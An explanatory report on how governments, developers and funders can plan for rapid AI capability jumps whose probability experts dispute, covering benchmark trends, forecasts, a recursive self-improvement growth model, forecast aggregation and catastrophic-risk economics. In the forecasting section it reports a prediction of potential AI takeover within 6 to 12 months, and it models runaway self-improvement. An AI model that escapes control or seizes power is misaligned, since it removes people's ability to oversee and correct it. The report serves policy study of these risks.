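# Planning for rapid AI capability jumps when their probability is disputed

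## What are planners uncertain about?

Planning for rapid AI capability jumps means deciding how much to prepare for a sharp acceleration in AI progress while experts disagree about whether one will happen. Some researchers and company leaders expect one within a few years, and others think it very unlikely. Governments, AI developers and funders have to make several decisions before the experts settle the matter.

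A civil emergency planner has to decide whether to include an AI scenario in the next national risk assessment, since ministries write plans and run exercises for the scenarios it lists. A regulator drafting a reporting duty has to decide how often companies must report, and a company can change a great deal between annual reports. An AI developer has to choose how much security to build around its next model before training shows what the model can do. A funder has to split a budget between doctoral programmes, whose graduates start work in five or six years, and projects that deliver results within a year.

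### Arrival, speed and diffusion

People who argue about when advanced AI will come are often arguing about different things. Arrival is the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability. A timeline is a forecast of that date, best given as a probability distribution. Speed is how fast capability grows after arrival. Diffusion is how quickly the effects reach firms, public services and households.

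The level that forecasters name most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Their report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and it treats the speed of capability gain as a further dispute of its own. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors directed and checked it.)

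The date AGI arrives, how fast it improves afterwards, and how fast institutions adapt to it can combine in almost any way. AGI might arrive in 2028 and improve slowly for a decade because each further gain needs new data centres, or it might arrive in 2045 and become vastly more capable within a year. In either case, hospitals and courts could take three years or fifteen to reorganise around it.

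In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. A good part of that 69-year gap probably comes from wording, since one question was about tasks and the other about occupations. Sarma and colleagues say that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption for both milestones. Sarma and colleagues also note that framing alone can move the estimate for a single milestone by ten to fifteen years.

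The most important uncertainty depends on the planner. Arrival matters most to the funder considering doctoral programmes, because students who graduate after AGI arrives will be too late to influence how it is built. Speed matters most to the regulator and the developer. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. The emergency planner needs to estimate diffusion, but a stolen model could do serious harm long before ordinary businesses adopt anything like it.

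### What counts as a rapid jump

A rapid jump is a gain in general AI capability that takes months when, on the earlier trend, it would have taken years. The term describes the speed of the gain and doesn't specify when it happens. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. If AGI came that soon through steady progress, it would arrive early without a rapid jump.

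A jump could be a step change, in which one new model is far better than its predecessor, perhaps because of a new training method, and progress then returns to its old rate. It could also be a sustained acceleration, in which AI systems take over more and more of AI research, so that each generation shortens the wait for the next. The difference matters to planners because a step change may be complete before anyone outside the company that built the model has measured it, whereas an acceleration should give outsiders some months to notice that progress is speeding up.

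In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the documentation for a new model from the AI developer Anthropic, thezvi reports that the evaluation organisation METR estimated AI was speeding up AI research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At a constant factor of 1.9, two years of research would take just under 13 months, and at a factor of 3 it would take eight. If capability rose in step with research, the higher rate would arguably amount to a rapid jump, but the lower one would not. Capability may rise more slowly, because experiments also need computing power, and faster research does not by itself produce more chips. Anthropic judged that the new model had not crossed the relevant autonomy threshold in its safety policy, but thezvi argues that nobody who had read METR's figures could be confident of that.

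### One half-year on two measures

Whether a jump has already happened depends on the measure, as the months from March to September 2026 show rather starkly.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Other new models did no better that spring. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a personal blog post by ddxgz, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model of that name reached 30.2% on 24 July. In early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new flagship and called the model "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model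 capabilities".

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is much broader. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces it, says the index combines at least four benchmark scores for each model from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen linearly at 14 points a year since September 2024. The record was 158.6 in March 2026 and 162.5 in June, and Epoch AI's September page on GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 167. That is a rise of a little over 8 points in half a year, compared with 7 at the trend rate.

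| Best score | March 2026 | June–July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | about 0.5% | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Both sets of figures can be right, because the measures respond differently to the same improvement. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than a person when they first solved the games. Instead, the improvement looked more abrupt, because a leading model generally played about as efficiently as a human once it had understood how a game worked. A score like this can stay near zero while models improve, then climb steeply once they understand the games. The ECI tends to smooth out a leap in one skill, because it also draws on dozens of other tests.

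The ECI is also imprecise at the top of its range. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide, over twice the width of the interval for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Six points is about five months of growth at the recent rate, so a jump worth a few months of progress could go undetected. A jump worth several years, as the definition requires, would be 30 points or more and very hard to miss, at least while the underlying benchmarks still had room for higher scores.

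The ARC-AGI-3 figures also depend heavily on how the test is run. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, the common software interface that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies like for like. ARC Prize recorded 99.9% with a second interface, which let GPT-6 Astra keep its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. On the Standard harness at a low reasoning setting, the same model scored 17.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, where the two settings were retained reasoning and the same kind of compression. A planner who compared the spring's 0.5% with September's 99.9% would be counting a change of interface as a gain in ability. The rise is still enormous on the like-for-like figures, but it covers only one kind of task. ARC Prize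 does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world.

Planners may also be unsure which period should define "the earlier trend". Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, sped up by 40% that October. Models without the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 had gained only 6 ECI points a year. The 8-point gain of mid-2026 equals about 17 months of progress at that older rate and seven months at the newer one. Neither figure amounts to a rapid jump, but a planner who last updated the baseline in 2023 would have been much more alarmed.

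Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the units. Epoch AI tested for acceleration using four metrics, and took the logarithm of METR's time horizon so that steady doubling would plot as a straight line. The same data plotted in hours curve upwards and look like a take-off.

More recent results do not settle the matter. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's own comparison with GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. The new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher at less than a third of the cost. The gain in ability is modest, but the lower cost may matter more to anyone worried about how widely firms will use these systems.

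### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known or measurable, from uncertainty, where they are not. An insurer pricing fire insurance for ten thousand houses faces risk, because it can estimate the rate of fires from past records. Planners have no comparable record of rapid jumps in AI capability, so they face uncertainty in Knight's sense.

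Later decision theorists used the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which probability is right. If an urn holds 100 balls, some red and some black, in an undisclosed proportion, a person betting on red knows the possible outcomes and what each pays, but not the odds. A planner is in a similar position if one expert puts the chance of a rapid jump this decade at 2%, another puts it at 40%, and everything else about the problem is clear.

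Planners are usually uncertain about more than the probability of a jump. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described deep uncertainty as not knowing, or being unable to agree on, the model that links actions to outcomes, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the outcomes. Rapid AI progress involves all three. Experts disagree about the model, because some expect automated research to speed up further research and others expect it to stall for lack of chips. This is part of why they give different probabilities. People who accepted the same forecast could still value the outcomes differently, as in Sarma and colleagues' example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

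More information may not resolve this. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. A single planner may be able to reduce the problem to ordinary risk by naming the odds at which he or she would bet. But a ministry has to justify its spending to people who would name other odds, and any single figure tends to become the focus of the dispute. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under such conditions. He favours methods, such as robust decision making, that look for options which hold up across many models of the future.

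### Ensembles and storylines

Planners who cannot agree on one forecast can still describe the range of possible futures. An ensemble is a set of many model runs or forecasts, often summarised as a probability distribution. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is an ensemble of many people's individual estimates, with a median of 2047. The spread around that median is as informative as the date itself. Planners cannot tell from the survey's arrival dates what the months before or after the milestone would look like, or whether capability would jump on the way there.

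A storyline is a causally coherent account of one way events could unfold, given without a probability. In an invented example, a developer's new model takes over most of the experiment design inside the company in March. Its successor, ready in June, runs whole research projects, but the company doesn't release it for fear of misuse. By September the model is several years ahead of anything on sale, and the government learns of it from a leak. Even without knowing how likely this is, an emergency planner can go through the story month by month and ask who would have known in June, and whether anyone outside the company had the legal power to act.

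Many planners treat a rapid jump in AI capabilities as a tail scenario, meaning one at the extreme of the range considered, often judged unlikely but with very large consequences if it happened. A plan or report's rapid case is the scenario in it that includes such a jump. Experts also dispute whether the rapid case belongs in the tail, since a forecaster who expects automated research to speed up its own progress would put it much nearer the middle.

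## How likely is a rapid jump, and why do estimates differ?

Few forecasters have estimated the probability of a rapid jump. Most estimate when AI will reach some level of capability, and planners have to infer the speed of progress from those estimates.

The estimates come from very different groups. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters (people who did unusually well on earlier forecasting questions). Its latest results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website where anybody can enter a forecast, and nearly 2,000 people have answered each of its two main questions about general AI. The AI Futures Project, the small research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, publishes the views of its own staff, most recently on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and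 colleagues, 2026).

| Forecaster and date | What AI must be able to do | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FRI, April–May 2026 | Outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Count as "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Count as the "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
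| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Replace a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The FRI dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The AI Futures milestone in the fourth row, the "superhuman AI researcher", is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

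Every row estimates when a capability will arrive, which leaves open how suddenly it will arrive. An expert whose median is 2050 may expect 24 years of steady progress or a sudden leap in 2049. The last row comes closest to an estimate of speed. AI still only assists with most research today, so beating the best experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027 would be a rapid jump by almost any baseline.

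Different definitions cannot explain the gap between the first row and the last. FRI's level is easier to reach, since a system could outperform nine in ten professionals and still lose to the best, yet FRI's experts expect it more than twenty years later. They answered six months before METR published a report on Anthropic that led several forecasters to change their estimates, but one report would probably not have shifted most of the panel's estimates by two decades.

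People who accept the METR report also disagree with each other. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others now treat a possibility as the baseline. In the same post, thezvi reports that the researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months.

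*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews about the process that might produce a jump, held in August and September 2025 with 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. It reports no probabilities. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same in turn. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews, and computing power came up as a limit in eleven.

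Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher said that people inside had watched earlier objections prove false. Sceptics answered that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Some company researchers also conceded that academics who see a clear path tend to leave universities for the companies.

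Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part in the interviews, so they cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues also gave participants a loose definition of an intelligence explosion. It described each generation of AI arriving faster than the last, which means acceleration, but it also included the term "exponential growth", which can mean growth at a constant rate.

### The feedback model

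Most of the technical argument about speed concerns one loop, in which AI does research that produces better AI. Economists describe it with an equation they already used for technological progress in general:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, the level of AI software, measured, for instance, by how much useful work the software gets out of a given chip. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

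The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate a given number of researchers can achieve.

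As long as humans do the research, R grows slowly and the increasing difficulty holds progress back. If AI does all of it, doubling A doubles the research that the same chips can perform. R is then proportional to A, which makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI does all the work, and if the two are equal, progress continues at a constant exponential rate.

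*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers into this model. It averages estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three fields of AI research and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A makes growth about 31% faster and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling is set at 4.5 months, roughly how long AI training efficiency has recently taken to double. The next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what used to take a year takes about five weeks.

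The 17 months begin only once AI has fully automated the research, and the calculation assumes that neither chips nor data run short. The inputs are also uncertain. Whether growth accelerates depends on whether the ratio of λ to β exceeds 1, and in two of the three fields the 90% interval extends well below 1 (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71). Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing very quickly, so some of the progress they credit to software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the ratio look too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make the ratio look too low.

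A λ of 1.40 is odd in itself, because it means twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress. The original economic model allows λ to be at most 1, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would not accelerate. If λ were 1 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

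It is also unclear what A stands for. A thousandfold gain in efficiency gives a company a thousand times as many AI workers of the same ability, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. They estimate that OpenAI's existing chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI of expert ability needed no more computing power than today's systems.

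### What could slow the loop or strengthen it

AI research consists largely of experiments, which need chips. If ten times as many AI researchers share one data centre, each can run only a tenth as many tests. Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not remove this limit, because it would enlarge the largest training runs, and so the experiments needed, by as much as it stretched the research budget. Computing power matters much less if small experiments reliably predict what happens at large scale. AI companies hold most of the data that could show whether they do.

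Looking at software alone may also understate the feedback. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors together. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, and higher economic output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive when these loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if the software loop alone would not. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors produces runaway growth within six years. Tasks that resist automation do not change the result if automation of the rest advances quickly enough. Six years would still let a government prepare in ways that 17 months would not, such as by training a cohort of doctoral students.

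The equation also assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, people or AI systems must first design, train and deploy a new version, and a large training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the generation time.

In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity in a finite time if λ is larger than β. Ord proves that this cannot happen if each cycle takes at least some minimum time, however much A gains per cycle. Infinitely many cycles would have to fit into a finite period. For example, if the first cycle took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, they would all finish within a year. Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could make the cycles arbitrarily short.

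Whether growth would approach infinity on some date matters less for planning than for mathematics. Suppose each three-month cycle adds A² to A. Starting from 2, A rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806 within nine months, but it doesn't approach infinity on any date. Growth of this kind is faster than exponential, and Ord regards it as the default form of an intelligence explosion. If A tracked general capability even loosely, nine months of such growth would be a rapid jump.

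### METR's doubling times

Forecasters who don't want to rely on the feedback model often extend a trend instead, usually METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the fitted period begins. The last column of the table starts from 12 hours, roughly the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and extends each trend by two years, counting 40 working hours to the week.

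| Period fitted | Doubling time | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 4 weeks |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 14 weeks |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 88 weeks |

AI could take on projects that would occupy a person for well over a year and a half if the fastest trend holds, or for a month if the slowest does. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the trend since 2024 and tentatively suggest that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. A longer period provides more data but includes years when companies built AI systems quite differently, while extrapolating from only the last two years can mean mistaking a short burst of progress for a lasting trend.

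Newer time-horizon measurements may not help much, because METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that point. There is also no agreed time horizon at which automation is complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give this as a reason for looking beyond time horizons. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

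### How far automation has got

Anthropic's own figures show AI doing far more of the company's work than it did a year ago. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI did 1% of the company's research and development work largely on its own, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% by August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

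Large shares like these can accompany modest gains in speed. If coding took up 30% of a project's time and AI reduced that to zero, the project would still take 70% as long as before.

METR tried to measure the speed of AI progress at Anthropic by examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks. On 5 November 2026, it reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), its main finding, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is making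 progress at the company about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the normal rate of 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9.

Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that anyone looking only at the public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Epoch AI's own index, which tracks the best models from all companies, has risen almost steadily since September 2024. METR adds that Anthropic's index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In that case, some of the acceleration would be a return to normal.

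Outsiders cannot check the report properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Outsiders can still weigh some of what METR saw. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the evaluation and that it has no confidence in this conclusion.

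AI progress could double in speed and still depend on people and new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), examine when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI could keep speeding up progress without growth in human labour or computing power for training. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of that work, the gains from automation had not reached this threshold by July 2026, but those from newer systems were probably getting close.

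AI agents have done less well when they had to produce research that experts would accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and stronger models have come out since, but the outcome fits what many of the interviewed researchers expected. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and they often thought having the ideas would be harder to automate. There is also evidence against this view. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshop standards can be laxer than those of the main programme. They also cite models that sometimes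 predict better than experts which research ideas will work.

Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion driven by software is possible and that governments should prepare for one urgently. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists warning about AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research. People with such different interests agree that the possibility is serious, but the paper gives no probability, so readers cannot tell whether any of them would put it at 5% or 50%.

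### Why track records cannot settle it

Nobody has a record of correctly predicting rapid jumps in general AI, so planners cannot use past accuracy on such jumps to choose between forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

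Waiting to see whether a jump happens gives planners little help in choosing between forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance of a jump by 2030, another gives 40%, and a planner trusts them equally. The first forecaster therefore gives a 98% chance of no jump, and the second gives 60%. If 2030 passes without a jump, the planner's trust should shift only to about 62–38 in favor of the first. A jump would favor the second forecaster by 20 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to help with the preparations.

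Forecasters can build a record on nearer-term questions, and the AI Futures Project has done more of this in public than most. Its estimates have swung widely. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive distribution gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The group reads the METR report as showing that AI did reach that speedup in November.

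Lifland and colleagues' model predicted progress that was too slow, and they have not yet established why. Their new forecasts come partly from keeping only the model runs that match METR's estimate. Those runs give a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, while simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The model's error is some reason to expect faster progress, but also some reason to trust its new forecasts less.

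Others were surprised in the same direction. thezvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. None of these forecasting errors shows who is right about a rapid jump. A forecaster could predict next quarter's benchmark scores accurately and still not know whether λ will exceed β once AI does all the research, because no company has reached that point.

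### Combining the estimates

A planner who cannot identify the best forecaster may combine all the forecasts, but the result can depend heavily on the method. Suppose five experts put the chance of a rapid jump by some date at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 10.6% and the median is 2%.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 40% becomes 0.667 and 0.1% becomes 0.001. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives odds of 0.0273, which convert to a probability of 2.7%.

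| Estimates combined | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 40% | 10.6% | 2% | 2.7% |
| The same without the 40% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| The same with 0.001% in place of 0.1% | 10.6% | 2% | 1.1% |

The mean depends heavily on the most worried expert, who contributes 8 of its 10.6 percentage points, and barely on the most sceptical one. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very low and very high estimates. An expert who says 0.001% instead of 0.1% cuts the result by more than half, although few people could explain what evidence would justify one number over the other. The median is unaffected by how extreme the outer estimates are.

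The best way to combine the experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If each expert has a different model of AI progress, and the planner thinks each model equally likely to be correct, the laws of probability imply that the planner's own probability is the mean of the estimates. With five experts, an estimate of 40% from one of them adds 8 percentage points to the mean, whatever the other four say. If the experts broadly share a model and differ because each judges the evidence with some error, the geometric mean of odds is easier to defend, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The median makes sense when the planner suspects that some answers are careless or strategic.

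The disagreement over rapid jumps seems to come more from different models than from small errors, which is a reason to combine estimates using the mean. But one very high estimate can raise the mean a lot. And no way of combining estimates can make them independent. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said their coworkers tended to think as they did, so five estimates from one company may contain little more information than one.

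## When is a small probability large enough to act on?

Planners who cannot agree on a probability can sometimes still agree on a decision, because they may only need to know whether the probability is above or below a certain level. Suppose a rapid jump would cause a loss L, and a measure that costs C would remove a fraction r of that loss. If the probability of the jump is p, the measure saves p × r × L on average. It is worth its cost if that is more than C, or in other words if:

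p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, meaning the probability of a scenario above which a given measure is worth its cost.

In a hypothetical example, a jump would cause $500 billion in losses, and each of three measures would reduce those losses by 2%, or $10 billion.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.1%? | Worth it at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
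| $5 million | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| $200 million | 2% | No | Yes |
| $2 billion | 20% | No | No |

If the experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, every expert should accept the $5 million measure and reject the $2 billion one. Only the decision on the $200 million measure depends on who is right, and it also depends on how the planner combines the estimates. The five estimates combined in the previous section have a mean of 10.6%, which clearly justifies the measure, and a median of 2%, at which it exactly breaks even. The decisions on the other two measures are the same with either figure.

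Some measures also bring a benefit B whether or not a jump happens, which reduces the numerator to C − B. A $200 million security upgrade that prevents $150 million of ordinary theft needs a jump probability of only 0.5% to be worthwhile. When B is at least as large as C, the measure is worthwhile however unlikely the jump is.

The fraction r may be harder to estimate than the probability. If the three measures removed only 0.2% of the loss, their thresholds would rise to 0.5%, 20% and 200%, so the third would be a waste of money even if the jump were certain. The fastest jumps probably have the lowest r, since they leave the least time for any measure to work.

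The probability also has to refer to the same event as the loss. A forecaster might give a 10% chance of a rapid jump, but only a 5% chance that such a jump would do $500 billion of damage. The probability to compare with the threshold is then 0.5%, which is too low to justify the $200 million measure. Forecasts of AI capability usually cover only the chance of the jump.

### Losses without a limit

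The damage from a jump could lie anywhere in a wide range, so L should be an average over that range. Economists studying climate change found that such an average can be infinite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem, which is that under certain assumptions there is no upper limit to what society should give up today for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption.

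One assumption is about whether the probability distribution has a thin or a fat tail. As outcomes get more extreme, their probability falls at least exponentially in a thin tail, such as that of the bell curve, and more slowly in a fat one. Weitzman expected fat tails because, even if economic growth follows a bell curve, people have to estimate the width of that curve from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the widths that remain possible gives a distribution that looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail. More data lowers the estimated probability of extreme outcomes, but no finite amount makes the tail thin.

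The other assumption is that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as a person's consumption falls toward zero. Economists often make this value proportional to 1/c^η, where c is consumption and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

A simplified calculation shows why the two assumptions together make the expected value of an extra dollar infinite. Suppose future consumption might halve once, twice, three times and so on, and each halving multiplies the value of an extra dollar by four. If one halving has a probability of 1 in 10, two have 1 in 100 and three have 1 in 1,000, their contributions to the expected value are 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064, and the whole series sums to two-thirds. If the probability of n halvings instead falls only in proportion to 1/n³, the contributions eventually grow.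 The tenth is about 260 times as large as the first, and the twentieth about 34 million times as large, so the sum has no limit. When η is greater than 1, the expected loss of welfare is also infinite. Any measure that removed a fixed share of such a loss would have a break-even probability of zero.

The infinity disappears if consumption cannot fall below some minimum, because the value of an extra dollar then has a ceiling, and so does its average. Weitzman himself added such a minimum. He tied it to the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. He tried valuing the survival of civilisation, per person, at 1,000 times current consumption. With η at 2 and a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, society should then be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. The same formula gives 33% if the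 multiple is 100, and about 5% if it is 10.

Weitzman regarded this sensitivity as the real problem. Economists can easily remove the infinity, but their answer then depends on a limit that nobody knows how to set. He noted that most economic models of climate change treated their central forecasts of damage as certain, and that the few that formally included uncertainty used thin tails or cut the tail off. From studies available in 2007, he roughly estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, but he called these figures wildly uncertain.

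He listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen potential disasters similar in size to climate change. He judged climate change more pressing than any of them, but admitted that this might be little more than raw intuition. He was most confident about asteroids, because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. On that reasoning, planners should worry more about the tail because there is no record of rapid jumps in AI, although the missing record doesn't show how likely a jump is.

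### Replies to the dismal theorem

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters a great deal in decisions under uncertainty. But he concluded that Weitzman's theorem requires both a fat tail and the right kind of risk aversion, and that these conditions do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he also objected that Weitzman's analysis contains no policy. The analysis implies that the future might be infinitely bad, but that does not help a government choose between two carbon taxes.

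Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argued that it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to grow without limit. With a limit, he found, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. The limit caps how much the worst outcomes count, so moderately bad ones can matter more. For example, suppose no loss can count for more than 100. A fat-tailed distribution with a 1% chance of a loss of 100 or far more and a 2% chance of a loss of 50 then gives an expected loss of 2. A thin-tailed distribution with a 5% chance of a loss of 50 and no chance of anything worse gives 2.5.

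Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) gives the most detailed assessment. It begins with an objection other economists had raised, that the theorem is about the first unit sent to the future and implies little about how much to send. That first unit may be infinitely valuable because someone in the future might otherwise have nothing. Once it has arrived, everyone has something, so the next unit has finite value and the best amount to send is well short of everything.

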